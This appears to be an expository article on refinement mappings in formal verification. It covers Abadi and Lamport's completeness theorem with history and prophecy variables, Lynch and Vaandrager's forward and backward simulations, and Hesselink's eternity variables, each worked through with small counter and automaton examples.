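According to Abadi and Lamport, every property has a machine-closed specification, so the condition restricts how people write S1 but not what they can describe with it. Lamport and Merz say that, except in rare cases, system specifications should be machine closed. They also say that adding a prophecy variable can destroy machine closure. This happens in the earlier counter that must reach 9, because j may start too low. It doesn't violate the theorem's condition, which applies to S1 before anyone adds variables.

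### Finite invisible nondeterminism

A specification has finite invisible nondeterminism, or is "fin" for short, if for every visible behavior η in O and every n ≥ 0, the set

{ ♮(σ|m) : m > 0, σ ∈ P, Πᴇ(σ|m) ≃ η|n }

is finite. Here σ|m is the first m states of σ, Πᴇ drops the internal state, ≃ means equality up to stuttering, and ♮ removes repeated states. In other words, once an observer has seen a finite part of a behavior, only finitely many internal histories could have produced it, if we ignore stuttering.

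The definition allows a choice among infinitely many values if the choice becomes visible at once. A machine that picks any integer can be fin if it displays the integer in the same step, but not if it hides the integer until the next step. Abadi and Lamport considered a weaker definition that only requires the choice to become visible eventually. They kept the stricter one because the weaker one would need more powerful prophecy variables and more complicated proofs.

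Their counterexample uses the unlimited counter from the previous section. Let S2 be the version with no supplementary property and a hidden countdown j, which may start at any natural number. Let S1 be the original counter without j, and let L1 require the count to stop. In both, an observer sees the count reach some number n and stay there. S1 is machine closed because any finite count can still stop. S2 meets the other condition, internal continuity, because it has no supplementary property. But S2 is not fin, since a display of 0 is compatible with infinitely many values of j.

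No refinement mapping can exist, even after we add a history variable and a prophecy variable to S1. Suppose there were such a mapping f, and let h₀ be one starting value of the history variable. For every n, S1 can count to n and stop. By H4 we can add history values to that run starting from h₀, and by P4 we can add prophecies by working back from its end. Since S2 can count up at most j more times, f must send the first state of this run to a state with j ≥ n. But P6 allows only finitely many prophecies for the first state of S1 and h₀, so f can give j only finitely many values there. If n is larger than all of these values, f cannot satisfy j ≥ n, so f is not a refinement mapping.

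When Lamport and Merz retell this example, they write that S1 does not satisfy the finiteness condition. But in their version S1 has no internal variables, so it satisfies the condition trivially. S2 fails the condition, as in the 1988 theorem.

### Internal continuity

A specification is internally continuous if every behavior σ that is a limit of P and whose visible part is in O also belongs to P. So if S forbids a complete behavior, we can tell from the behavior's visible part, which may be infinite, and some finite portion of the complete behavior. A machine-closed specification is internally continuous exactly when it allows every complete behavior that its machine can produce and whose visible part is allowed. Every specification whose allowed behaviors form a safety property is internally continuous, because P then contains all its limits.

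Abadi and Lamport's counterexample uses a counter with a hidden bit. In S2, the visible number starts at 0 and goes up by one at each step. The hidden bit b is either t or f and never changes. The supplementary property L2 forbids runs that stop with b = f and runs that go on forever with b = t, so b indicates from the beginning whether the run will stop. S1 is the same counter with no internal state and no supplementary property, so it may stop anywhere or never. S1 and S2 have the same visible behaviors.

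S1 is machine closed because it has no supplementary property. S2 is fin because at most two internal histories fit what an observer has seen so far. But S2 is not internally continuous. Counting forever with b = t violates L2, even though its visible part is allowed, since S2 can count forever with b = f, and each of its finite beginnings also begins an allowed run that stops later.

A prophecy variable that never changes does not solve the problem. Suppose p is t or f from the start, and the mapping copies p into b. This variable satisfies P6, since it has only two values, and it satisfies the other conditions on prophecy variables too, but the mapping fails R4. By P5, the supplementary property cannot depend on p, so S1 with p added still allows the endless count with p = t, and the mapping turns this into a behavior that L2 forbids. In the ten-digit display, a wrong prophecy is harmless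 because it blocks the step that would contradict it. But the prophecy that a run will stop blocks no step, since at every point the run could still stop later.

Abadi and Lamport show that no other prophecy variable works either. The extended S1 has a run that stops at 0, one that stops at 1, one that stops at 2, and so on. L2 forces the mapping to give b = t throughout each of them. P6 allows only finitely many prophecies at each count. So, once loops in which only the prophecy changes are removed, infinitely many of these runs share the same beginning up to the count 0, infinitely many of those share the same continuation up to 1, and so on. Joining the shared parts gives an endless run. Each of its states also occurs in a run that stops, so the mapping gives b = t throughout, which L2 forbids in an endless run. Adding a history variable first doesn't change the argument.

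We can make any specification internally continuous by enlarging L to include every behavior in M whose visible part is already in O. This adds no visible behaviors. In the example, it removes the link between b and stopping, so the mapping can set b = t everywhere. The enlargement preserves finite invisible nondeterminism if M itself is fin, but otherwise may not. It may also make R4 harder to check, because showing that a mapped behavior satisfies the enlarged L2 may require showing that S2 allows its visible part, which is the original problem.

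### How the proof builds the variables and the mapping

The proof uses the same three definitions for every pair of specifications. The history variable stores the whole run of S1 so far, the prophecy variable stores a finite run of S2 that would look the same to an observer, and the mapping returns the last state of that finite run.

The earlier display of ten arbitrary digits, shortened to two, shows how this works. If the digits are 4 and then 7, the variables take these values (for S2, the table gives only its hidden list of digits still to come):

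| Digits shown | History h | Prophecy p | Mapped state of S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | [4, 7] | [4, 7] |
| 4 | none; 4 | [4, 7]; [7] | [7] |
| 4, 7 | none; 4; 4, 7 | [4, 7]; [7]; [ ] | [ ] |

The prophecy variable p records S2's past, but it also predicts the future, because the early states of S2 already contain the later digits. It can have any of a hundred values before any digit appears, ten after the first digit, and only one after the second.

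In general, a state of S1ʰ is a pair (s, h), where h is a finite beginning of some behavior in P1 and ends in s. Initially h contains one state, and each step appends the new state. H1, H3 and H5 follow directly from this definition. The proofs of H2 and H4 use machine closure. If (s, h) is a state of S1ʰ and the machine of S1 can step from s to s′, H4 requires S1ʰ to have a matching step, so h followed by s′ must also be the beginning of a behavior in P1. This sequence is a finite run of the machine, so machine closure guarantees that some continuation of it satisfies L1. The same argument, applied to runs of length one, proves H2.

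A state of S1ʰᵖ is a triple (s, h, p), where p is a finite beginning of some behavior in P2, without stuttering, that looks the same as h to an observer. Initially p contains one state. There are two kinds of step:

- p gains one state, while S1ʰ takes a step or stays where it is.
- p stays the same, while S1ʰ takes a step.

To check P4, suppose S1ʰ steps from (s, h) to (s′, h′) and the prophecy afterwards is p′. We find the earlier prophecy p by cutting p′ back to its longest prefix that matches h. If this removes nothing, p′ was already the prophecy before the step. Otherwise, every removed state looks like s′ to an observer. The machine can add the first removed state during the step from s to s′, and the others one at a time in extra steps that change only p. These extra steps also handle the clocks of the previous section, where S2 takes more steps than S1. P2 has a similar proof, and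 P1, P3 and P5 follow from the definition.

P6 requires each pair (s, h) to have at least one prophecy and only finitely many. At least one exists because S1 implements S2. The history h begins some behavior in P1, and S2 allows the visible part of that behavior, so some behavior in P2 has a beginning that matches h. There are finitely many because S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism (fin). In the unlimited countdown, this construction would give infinitely many prophecies for the first state.

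The mapping is f(s, h, p) = last(p), the last state in p. R1 holds because p and h look the same to an observer, so their last states do too. R2 holds because an initial p consists of a single initial state of S2. R3 holds because p either stays the same or grows by one step of S2.

The proof of R4 uses the remaining hypothesis, internal continuity. If we apply f to each state of an infinite behavior of S1ʰᵖ, every finite beginning of the result equals some value of p, up to stuttering. Each value of p begins a behavior in P2, so the result is a limit of P2. Its visible part is a visible behavior of S1, so S2 allows it because S1 implements S2. By internal continuity, a limit of P2 with an allowed visible part belongs to P2, so the result satisfies L2. The proof fails at this step in the hidden-bit example because the endless count with b = t is a limit of P2 but does not belong to P2.

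Lamport insisted on rewriting Abadi's original proofs in a structured style, in which every statement lists the earlier statements that justify it. Lamport recalls in his note on the Abadi and Lamport paper that the rewriting exposed several minor errors in the proofs but none in the results.

### Safety without internal continuity

When S2 is not internally continuous, a refinement mapping can still prove the safety part of the claim. In a separate theorem, Abadi and Lamport prove that if S1 implements S2, S1 is machine closed, and the machine of S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism, then the machine of S1 without L1 implements the machine of S2 without L2.

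To prove it, take any visible behavior that the machine of S1 can produce, even one that L1 forbids. By machine closure, each of its finite beginnings also begins a visible behavior that S1 allows. S2 allows that behavior too, so the machine of S2 can produce each of these finite beginnings. Showing that it can also produce the whole infinite behavior requires the machine of S2 to be fin. If it is, only finitely many internal histories fit each finite beginning, and König's lemma joins them into one infinite run, as it joined finite chains of prophecies in the previous section.

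The completeness theorem then applies to the two machines on their own. A specification without a supplementary property is always machine closed and internally continuous, and the theorem assumes the machine of S2 is fin. So after we add history and prophecy variables, a mapping that satisfies R1 to R3 must exist. In the hidden-bit example, dropping L2 leaves a bit that constrains nothing. We can map the bit to t everywhere and still prove that S1 only ever counts up by one.

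The unlimited countdown shows that this theorem also needs its finiteness condition. S1 implements S2, but the machine of S1 does not implement the machine of S2, because without L1 the machine of S1 can count forever, while the machine of S2 must stop when j reaches 0.

Writing S2 differently avoids this problem, because every visible safety property has a machine that is fin. Abadi and Lamport build such a machine, whose only internal state is a list of everything the observer has seen so far, so each visible beginning has exactly one internal history. They conclude that refinement mappings can always prove safety if the specifications are suitably written. They say they do not know whether anything similar holds for arbitrary liveness properties.

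### What the theorem leaves open

The converse of the theorem is false, because a refinement mapping can exist even when the conditions fail. Every specification has a refinement mapping to itself that leaves each state unchanged, including specifications that violate the conditions, such as the unlimited countdown.

Abadi and Lamport weaken the conditions on S2 slightly, requiring only that P2 contain a property that is fin and internally continuous and has the same visible behaviors as P2. For example, suppose S2 picks a hidden natural number at the start and never uses it. S2 is not fin, but keeping only the runs in which the number is 0 removes the infinite choice without changing the visible behaviors. This doesn't help with the unlimited countdown, because any set of runs we keep must include counts to every n and so must start with infinitely many values of j.

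Later work removes more of the conditions with other kinds of variable. For instance, Hesselink's *Eternity variables to prove simulation of specifications* (2005) eliminates two conditions and weakens a third, internal continuity.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can write the mapping down. Abadi and Lamport treat specifications as sets of states and behaviors, and say they do not know which languages can describe the variables and mappings the proof constructs. A related question is which properties have specifications that are fin and internally continuous. In a sufficiently expressive language, every property does, since one can specify it without any internal state. They also note that one could invent a language so poor that no specification in it meets the conditions. They consider the question interesting only for languages people might use, such as forms of temporal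 logic, which express statements about how things change over time.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find a mapping. To define p, one must know which finite runs of S2 match each run of S1, and the proof that a match always exists assumes that S1 implements S2, so one can't use the construction to check whether it does. Even for a correct system, h would hold the entire run so far, and invariants would have to describe whole runs rather than single moments.

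Lamport and Merz make the same criticism of their own later completeness proofs, which also record whole behaviors in auxiliary variables. They say a completeness result matters because it shows that a proof method has no inherent limitations, but that it doesn't explain how to use the method. Copying the reasoning of such a proof would, in their words, place "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof".

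## What do forward and backward simulations show about which variable is needed?

Abadi and Lamport's proof always adds both a history variable and a prophecy variable, even when a system needs only one. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, show how to tell which one is needed. They study relations, including forward and backward simulations, that may link one state of S1 to several states of S2. A history variable is enough to obtain a mapping exactly when a forward simulation exists, and a prophecy variable is enough exactly when a backward simulation exists.

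### Automata and traces

Lynch and Vaandrager describe a system by its actions rather than by the visible parts of its states. An automaton has a set of states, including at least one start state, a set of actions, and a set of steps. A step s′ –a→ s leads from state s′ to state s through action a. One action, τ, is internal. The others are external, meaning an observer can see them. An execution begins in a start state and follows finitely or infinitely many steps. Its trace is the sequence of its external actions. S1 implements S2 when every trace of S1 is also a trace of S2.

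Internal actions play the role of stuttering. We write s′ =a⇒ s if the automaton can get from s′ to s by taking one external action, a, and any number of internal steps. If a is τ, it takes only internal steps, or none.

The unlimited countdown can be restated using two automata, S1 and S2, whose states are the natural numbers. S1 starts at 0, and each action a takes it from n to n + 1. S2 may start at any number, and each action a takes it from n to n − 1 until it reaches 0. Both can do a any finite number of times, but only S1 can do it forever. Finite invisible nondeterminism ("fin") again excludes this case. An automaton is fin if it has finitely many start states and, from any state, a given finite sequence of external actions can lead to only finitely many states. If S2 is fin and has all the finite traces of S1, it also has all the infinite ones.

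Two other kinds of automaton matter for the results below:

- An automaton is deterministic if it has one start state and, from any state, a given finite sequence of external actions leads to at most one state. The trace so far therefore determines the present state. The automaton may still have a choice of what to do next, as long as different choices show up as different external actions.
- An automaton is a forest if exactly one execution leads to each state. The present state therefore determines the whole past. Equivalently, every state is reachable, no step leads into a start state, and exactly one step leads into each other state.

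### Three ways to match steps

A refinement is a function r from the states of S1 to the states of S2 that meets two conditions:

- If s is a start state of S1, then r(s) is a start state of S2.
- If S1 has a step s′ –a→ s, then r(s′) =a⇒ r(s) in S2.

This is close to a refinement mapping without the liveness condition R4, but it lets one step of S1 match several steps of S2. A clock that advances ten seconds at a time needs no extra variable here, because each of its steps can match ten steps of a one-second clock.

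A forward simulation is a relation f between the states of S1 and those of S2. Write f[s] for the set of states of S2 that f relates to s. The conditions are:

- If s is a start state of S1, then f[s] contains at least one start state of S2.
- If S1 has a step s′ –a→ s and u′ is in f[s′], then some u in f[s] satisfies u′ =a⇒ u.

A backward simulation is a relation b with these conditions:

- For every state s of S1, b[s] contains at least one state.
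- If s is a start state of S1, then every state in b[s] is a start state of S2.
- If S1 has a step s′ –a→ s and u is in b[s], then some u′ in b[s′] satisfies u′ =a⇒ u.

A forward simulation has to find a matching state after each step, and a backward simulation has to find one before it.

The three-bit clock shows how a forward simulation can exist when no refinement does. Let each tick be an external action that outputs the new lowest bit. S1 has only the states 0 and 1, and S2 counts from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0. A forward simulation relates 0 to the clock values 0, 2, 4 and 6, and relates 1 to the values 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each tick takes an even value to an odd one, and vice versa.

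This clock has no backward simulation. S1 starts in state 0 and S2 can start only at 0, so b[0] would contain only the clock value 0. But S1 can return to state 0 after two ticks. The clock value two ticks before 0 is 6, so b[0] would also have to contain 6.

### Why the backward kind has extra conditions

A forward simulation proves that S1 implements S2 by constructing a matching execution of S2 for any execution of S1. The construction begins at a start state of S2 related to the first state of the S1 execution. The step condition then supplies a matching move of S2 for every step of S1, so the construction can continue forever.

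With a backward simulation b, we take a finite execution of S1, choose a state of S2 related to its last state, and work backward. The start condition guarantees that we end in a start state of S2. The relation b must relate every state of S1 to at least one state of S2 so that we always have a state to begin from. Without this requirement, the empty relation would meet the other two conditions for any pair of automata, and we could wrongly conclude that any automaton implements any other.

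Backward simulation needs another condition for infinite executions, because they have no last state. In the earlier example, S1 counts up forever and S2 counts down from an arbitrary number. The relation that links every state of S1 to every state of S2 is a backward simulation, because every state of S2 is a start state and S2 can reach any m from m + 1. But only S1 can perform the action a forever.

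Lynch and Vaandrager therefore require b to be image-finite, meaning that each set b[s] is finite. König's lemma then gives an infinite matching execution from the finite ones, as it did for prophecy variables. Griffioen and Vaandrager show in *A Theory of Normed Simulations* why no image-finite relation exists in the counting example. If b relates state i of S1 to state j of S2, it must also relate i − 1 to j + 1, i − 2 to j + 2, and so on down to 0 and i + j. Every i is related to some j, so 0 must be related to arbitrarily large numbers, and b[0] is infinite. In *Eternity variables to prove simulation of specifications*, Hesselink describes the starting value in a similar example as a prophecy of doomsday.

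Forward simulations and history variables do not need such a condition because every execution has a beginning but may have no end.

Often there is no need to check separately that a backward simulation is image-finite, because it always is when every state of S1 is reachable and S2 is fin. Bengt Jonsson found that a weaker condition is also enough, namely that every infinite execution of S1 passes infinitely often through states with finite images. Lynch and Vaandrager don't use this condition because checking it requires reasoning about whole executions, and the purpose of a simulation is to reason only about states and steps.

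### A choice between b and c

Suppose that S1 does a and then chooses between b and c, while S2 makes this choice during a. Their steps are:

- S1: s0 –a→ s1, s1 –b→ s2, s1 –c→ s3.
- S2: u0 –a→ u1, u0 –a→ u2, u1 –b→ u3, u2 –c→ u4.

S1 starts in s0 and S2 starts in u0. An observer of either system sees a followed by b, or a followed by c, and either system may stop early. Each therefore implements the other.

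No forward simulation from S1 to S2 exists. Such a simulation would have to relate s0 to u0, since u0 is the only start state of S2. When S1 does a and reaches s1, S2 must move to u1 or u2, and the simulation must relate s1 to that state. But S1 can do either b or c from s1, while S2 can't do c from u1 or b from u2. No refinement exists either, because every refinement is also a forward simulation.

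The following relation is a backward simulation:

| State of S1 | Related states of S2 |
|---|---|
| s0 | u0 |
| s1 | u1 and u2 |
| s2 | u3 |
| s3 | u4 |

Every state of S1 has a related state, and the start state s0 is related only to the start state u0. For the step from s1 to s2, S2 must end in u3, so it started in u1, which is related to s1. For the step from s1 to s3, S2 must end in u4, so it started in u2, which is also related to s1. For the step from s0 to s1, S2 may end in u1 or u2, and it can reach either from u0 by doing a. All the sets are finite, so the relation would also cover infinite traces if there were any.

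The backward simulation depends on S1 having separate final states. Suppose that S1 instead ends in the same state s2 after b and after c, and that S2 is unchanged. The argument against a forward simulation still holds, but now no backward simulation exists either. Any state of S2 related to s2 would have to be reachable by both b and c, to match the two steps into s2. But u3 is reachable only by b, u4 only by c, and the remaining states by neither. This version needs a history variable as well as a prophecy variable, because S2's final state records which action was taken and S1's does not.

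### From relations to variables

Lynch and Vaandrager define history and prophecy variables in terms of simulations. Let S1ᵛ be S1 with a variable v added, so that its states are pairs (s, v). Then v is a history variable if the relation that links each s to all pairs (s, v) is a forward simulation from S1 to S1ᵛ, and the function that drops v is a refinement from S1ᵛ to S1. It is a prophecy variable if the same conditions hold with a backward simulation in place of the forward one. More generally, a history relation is any forward simulation whose inverse is a refinement, and a prophecy relation is any backward simulation with the same property.

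The requirement on the inverse prevents the variable from adding behavior. Klarlund and Schneider proposed a definition of history information that requires only the forward simulation. Lynch and Vaandrager point out that adding a variable that meets only this requirement may change what an observer sees.

They then prove that a forward simulation from S1 to S2 exists if and only if we can add a history variable to S1 and find a refinement from the result to S2. Given a forward simulation f, the proof takes the related state of S2 itself as the history variable:

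- The states of the new automaton are the pairs (s, u) in which f relates s to u.
- A pair is a start state if s and u are both start states.
- The pair (s′, u′) can move to (s, u) by the action a if s′ =a⇒ s in S1 and u′ =a⇒ u in S2.

Dropping s gives a refinement to S2, because the second component makes only moves that S2 allows. Dropping u gives a refinement to S1 for the same reason. Adding u also never blocks S1. If the new automaton is in (s′, u′) and S1 can step from s′ to s, the forward simulation guarantees a state u in f[s] that S2 can reach from u′ by the same action, so the pair can move to (s, u). This is Abadi and Lamport's condition H4 on history variables.

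In the clock example, the construction produces the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) and so on up to (1, 7). The second component is the counter h that earlier repaired the mapping.

For the converse, a history relation is a forward simulation by definition, and so is a refinement. Forward simulations compose, so a history relation from S1 to a middle automaton, followed by a refinement from there to S2, gives a forward simulation from S1 to S2.

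The same construction turns a backward simulation b into a prophecy variable and a refinement, and the conditions on b give the conditions on prophecy variables. Every state related to a start state is itself a start state, so every prophecy that accompanies a start state is a valid starting value, as P2′ requires. The step condition supplies an earlier prophecy for each later one, as in P4′. Each set b[s] is finite and nonempty, so each state of S1 has at least one prophecy and only finitely many, as P6 requires.

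In the example with b and c, the construction gives five states: (s0, u0), (s1, u1), (s1, u2), (s2, u3) and (s3, u4). After a, the new automaton is in (s1, u1), from which it can only do b, or in (s1, u2), from which it can only do c. The second component therefore predicts whether b or c will follow, which state s1 of S1 leaves open. The refinement to S2 maps each state to its second component.

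These variables differ slightly from Abadi and Lamport's because the two papers treat internal actions and stuttering slightly differently. Lynch and Vaandrager say that a small restriction would make them match exactly, but would disrupt either the relationships among the simulations or the match with earlier work on actions. They warn that results about simulations often do not carry over exactly from one model to another.

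### When a mapping must exist

Suppose that every finite trace of S1 is also a trace of S2. What must then exist depends on the form of the two automata:

| S1 | S2 | What is enough to obtain a refinement to S2 |
|---|---|---|
| forest | deterministic | no added variable |
| any automaton | deterministic | a history variable |
| forest | any automaton | a prophecy variable |
| any automaton | any automaton | a history variable, then a prophecy variable |

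If S2 is fin, the prophecy variables in the last two rows need only finitely many values for each state of S1, and the refinement then proves that S2 has S1's infinite traces as well as its finite ones. A deterministic automaton is always fin. If S2 is not fin, the variables and the refinement still exist, but they prove only that S2 has S1's finite traces.

The proofs all match states that can be reached by the same trace. If S1 is a forest, each state s of S1 has one past and therefore one trace leading to it. If S2 is also deterministic, that trace leads to one state of S2. Mapping s to that state defines a function, which is a refinement.

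If S2 is deterministic but S1 is not a forest, several traces may lead to s. We relate s to the state that S2 reaches after each of them, which gives a forward simulation. Suppose a trace β leads S1 to s′ and S2 to u′, and S1 then does a. Then β followed by a is also a trace of S2. Since u′ is the only state that S2 can be in after β, S2 must be able to do a from u′. If S2 were not deterministic, it might be able to do a only from some other state that follows β, as in the example with b and c, where u1 and u2 both follow a.

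If S1 is a forest but S2 is not deterministic, we get a backward simulation by relating each state s of S1 to the states that S2 can be in after the one trace that leads to s. (Lynch and Vaandrager leave out any state that S2 reaches only by taking further internal steps after completing the trace, so that start states are related only to start states.) Any execution that takes S2 to a state related to s must have passed through a state related to the state before s. The forest condition ensures that there is only one such previous state to match.

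For the general case, we first add a history variable that records the whole execution of S1 so far. Lynch and Vaandrager call the result the unfolding of S1. It is always a forest, because each state contains its own past, so the third row of the table applies. Abadi and Lamport's proof uses a history variable of the same kind, and Lynch and Vaandrager credit A. P. Sistla with the combination of history and backward simulation. In the example where S1 merges its two final states, the history variable only has to store whether the last action was b or c.

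The averaging system, where S1 stores a count and a sum and S2 stores the whole list, is an example of the second row. The inputs and outputs so far determine the list, so S2 is deterministic and a history variable must be enough.

The table gives sufficient conditions, so a system may need fewer variables than its row indicates. In the display of ten arbitrary digits, S1 only needs to store how many digits have appeared. S1 is not a forest because many executions lead to the same count, and S2 is not deterministic because it may start with any list. Following the table, we would add both variables, but the prophecy variable that holds the remaining digits is enough on its own.

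Two further results show when adding a variable doesn't help. If S1 is a forest and a forward simulation to S2 exists, then a refinement exists without any added variable. The proof picks one related state of S2 for each start state of S1 and follows the unique step into each later state. A history variable adds nothing here because each state of S1 already determines its past. If S2 is deterministic, every state of S1 is reachable, and a backward simulation exists, then that simulation relates each state of S1 to exactly one state of S2, so it is already a refinement. A prophecy variable adds nothing here because S2 never makes a hidden choice before S1 does.

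### Whether the order matters

For finite traces, we can also add the prophecy variable first and the history variable second. Lynch and Vaandrager describe an extreme prophecy variable that holds the entire rest of a finite execution, starting from the present state. It can be added to every finite execution of S1 but to no infinite one, because each prediction covers only finitely many steps.

For infinite traces the order can matter, even if S2 is fin. In one reading of Lynch and Vaandrager's example, S1 outputs any number of zeros and may at any point output a positive number and stop. S2 has the same traces, but its hidden state gradually limits which positive number it can output. After k zeros, the state allows either one particular number from 1 to k or only numbers above k, so S2 can be in k + 1 different states.

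If we first add a history variable that counts the zeros, each state of S1 needs only k + 1 prophecies. Without the count, S1 is in the same state after any number of zeros. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that no image-finite backward simulation followed by a forward simulation leads from S1 to S2, so we cannot start by adding a prophecy variable with finitely many values for each state.

### Relating a state to sets of states

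A forward-backward simulation does the work of both variables with a single relation. It relates each state of S1 to one or more nonempty sets of states of S2. Write g[s] for the collection of sets related to s. The conditions are:

- If s is a start state of S1, then g[s] includes a set that contains only start states of S2.
- If S1 has a step s′ –a→ s and U′ is a set in g[s′], then g[s] includes a set U such that every u in U satisfies u′ =a⇒ u for some u′ in U′.

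The choice of the next set goes forward in time, and the matching of states inside the sets goes backward. The version of the b-or-c example with one final state in S1 has neither a forward nor a backward simulation, but it has this forward-backward simulation:

| State of S1 | Related sets of states of S2 |
|---|---|
| s0 | {u0} |
| s1 | {u1, u2} |
| s2 | {u3} and {u4} |

The state s1 has one set with two members, because S1 can reach s1 in only one way but S2 may already have made either choice. The state s2 has two sets with one member each, because S1 may have arrived by b or by c. If it arrived by b, we choose {u3}, since S2 can reach u3 by doing b from u1 in the earlier set. If it arrived by c, we choose {u4}, since S2 can reach u4 from u2.

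A forward-backward simulation, which relates each state of S1 to sets of states of S2, exists whenever S2 has all the finite traces of S1. If S2 also has finite invisible nondeterminism (fin), these sets can all be finite, and the simulation then guarantees that S2 has all the infinite traces of S1 too. To prove this, Lynch and Vaandrager show that a forward-backward simulation is equivalent to a forward simulation from S1 to an intermediate automaton followed by a backward simulation from that automaton to S2. The states of the intermediate automaton can be these sets.

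The fin condition is needed even when S2 has all the infinite traces of S1. Suppose S1 does a any number of times and then b, or does a forever. S2 has the same traces, but decides at the start how many times it will do a, or that it will never stop. A set related to the start state of S1 would have to include a start state of S2 for every possible number of a's, so it can't be finite.

Lynch and Vaandrager also define backward-forward simulations, which compose the two kinds of simulation in the opposite order. They are equally powerful for finite traces, but the example with the zeros shows that they can fail for infinite traces when we require finite images.

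### Which kind people use

Griffioen and Vaandrager observe that higher-level specifications are often deterministic, while implementations are rarely forests. The second row of the table therefore applies far more often than the third, which explains why forward simulations are enough for so many proofs. In 1995, Lynch and Vaandrager wrote that refinements, history variables and forward simulations had been used extensively to verify concurrent algorithms, while backward simulations and prophecy variables had proved useful in only a few cases.

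A backward simulation can also take more work to check, because real proofs rely on invariants. In a forward simulation, one may assume that the states one starts from satisfy them. In a backward simulation, one must also show that each earlier state of S2 satisfies the invariant of S2. A prophecy variable gives the same power but lets the main argument run forward in time, which *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (2026) describes as the more intuitive direction. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) combines forward steps, backward steps and prophecy to simplify safety proofs for Paxos and Raft, two protocols that let a group of computers agree on shared data.

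The definitions also cause trouble for proof-checking software, because one step of S1 may match a whole sequence of steps of S2, which a person often has to supply by hand. Griffioen and Vaandrager avoid this with normed simulations. For each step of S1, S2 can do nothing, if the step is internal and the states still match, take one matching step, or take one internal step that lowers a number called the norm, after which the step of S1 still has to be matched. The norm can't fall forever, so S2 must eventually complete the match. The countdown in a stuttering variable serves the same purpose. Normed forward and backward simulations together are still complete when S2 is fin, although some pairs of automata have an ordinary forward simulation but no normed one.

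### Liveness

Lynch and Vaandrager leave out liveness for simplicity. Their automata have no supplementary property, so machine closure and internal continuity do not apply, and fin is the only condition from the original theorem that reappears.

As a result, a simulation can't show that S1 ever does anything. Suppose S2 describes a database that receives a query and then answers it. An implementation that accepts the query and never answers has the trace "query", which is also a trace of S2, because an execution may end at any point. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (Attie, 2008) therefore marks some executions of each automaton as live and requires every trace of a live execution of S1 to be a trace of a live execution of S2, which ordinary simulations don't guarantee.

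Earlier extensions of simulations to liveness required reasoning about whole executions to prove that if an execution of S1 is live, the corresponding execution of S2 is also live. Attie instead describes liveness using pairs of state sets, one called Red and the other Green. An execution is live if, for every pair, it visits Green infinitely often whenever it visits Red infinitely often. Attie's simulations relate the pairs of S1 to those of S2, and one can check them using only finite pieces of executions. Such pairs can express every liveness property if one may add history variables.

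## Can a mapping be guaranteed without conditions, and at what price?

In the completeness theorem, machine closure restricts S1, while finite invisible nondeterminism ("fin") and internal continuity restrict S2. Later authors removed all three conditions by letting the added variable or constant hold information about an entire infinite behavior. A mapping then exists whenever S1 implements S2. But the proof must establish facts about whole behaviors, which refinement mappings are meant to make unnecessary.

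### A looser definition of prophecy

Abadi and Lamport suggested a way to drop both conditions on S2. They replace P6, which allows each state only finitely many prophecies, with the requirement that adding the prophecy variable p leaves the visible behaviors unchanged. The prophecy can then be a complete infinite behavior τ of S2, with a number n marking the current position in it. The first n states of τ must look the same to an observer as the run so far. Each step adds 1 to n, and the mapping returns the nth state of τ.

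They considered this result "of little practical value" because of the new requirement. The other conditions already ensure that S1ᵖ has no visible behaviors that S1 lacks, but the reverse, that S1 implements S1ᵖ, must still be proved. Avoiding a direct proof that S1 implements S2 would therefore require a direct proof that S1 implements another specification.

Abadi and Lamport only sketched this result, and the sketch fails when S2 is not internally continuous. In their counterexample, S2's hidden bit b must be t in a count that stops and f in an endless one, so a mapping must give b = f in the first state of an endless count. But S1ᵖ can also halt in that state, because P5 prevents p from affecting which runs L1 allows. The mapping then produces a stopped count with b = f, which L2 forbids. This argument doesn't use P6, so replacing P6 can't fix the sketch.

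### Eternity variables

A finiteness condition can be too restrictive, even though every computer has finite memory. *Eternity variables to prove simulation of specifications* gives an example that requires a prophecy of a database transaction's sequence number. A bound on the prophesied number would also bound the number of transactions, but the specification should let the database run indefinitely.

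Hesselink's alternative is an eternity variable m, which takes its value before the run starts and never changes. Let M be the set of its possible values, and let R be a relation between states of S1 and values in M. R must satisfy one condition:

- For every behavior s0, s1, s2, … of S1, there is a value m in M that R relates to every one of these states.

The states of the extended specification are the pairs (s, m) that R allows. Its initial states are those of S1 with m attached, its steps are those of S1 with m unchanged, and its supplementary property does not depend on m.

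The soundness proof is short. Dropping m from a behavior of the extended specification leaves a behavior of S1. Conversely, for every behavior of S1, the condition on R guarantees a value of m that fits the whole behavior, and attaching that value to every state gives a behavior of the extended specification. Because an eternity variable holds a single prediction for the whole run, the proof doesn't need König's lemma and M can be infinite.

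One of Hesselink's examples needs infinitely many predictions. S1 counts up from 0, may jump back to 0 from any positive number, and must jump back infinitely often. S2 does the same, but fixes the highest value of each climb when the climb begins. The proof first adds to S1 the history variables n, which counts the finished climbs, and q, which lists their highest values. It then adds an eternity variable m, an infinite list of numbers that must agree with q on every finished climb.

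Every behavior of S1 has such a list, because it finishes every climb it starts. The list is numbered from 0, so m[n] is the predicted height of the current climb. If the count passes m[n], it can never jump back without contradicting m, so L1 excludes the run. The mapping sets S2's chosen height to m[n] during a climb and to 0 when the count is 0. Proving that the list exists and that runs that overshoot are excluded requires reasoning about whole behaviors. The rest of the proof checks single steps in the usual way.

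### Completeness and the right to stop

To prove completeness, Hesselink uses a history variable that records the run so far and an eternity variable that holds a complete matching behavior of S2. The mapping uses the length of the record as a position in that behavior and returns the state at that position. S2 no longer needs finite invisible nondeterminism (fin), because any number of its behaviors may match the same beginning of a run.

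S1 no longer has to be machine closed either. In the earlier hour-clock example, the machine of S1 could jump from 3 to 9 although L1 forbade it. A record that contains such a jump does not begin any allowed behavior of S1, so R does not relate it to any value of m. The extended specification therefore has no state with that record and cannot make the jump.

The theorem still has a condition, which Hesselink calls preservation of quiescence. A behavior is quiescent at a state if the system would also be allowed to stop there forever. For every behavior of S1, S2 must have a matching behavior that may stop wherever S1 may stop. Otherwise, the extended S1 could stop partway through the behavior predicted by m, and the mapping would produce a shortened behavior that L2 forbids. Abadi and Lamport's sketch has the same gap. The first version of Hesselink's theorem omitted this condition and was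 wrong. Hesselink noticed only a few weeks before the 2002 conference, when the proceedings were already in print.

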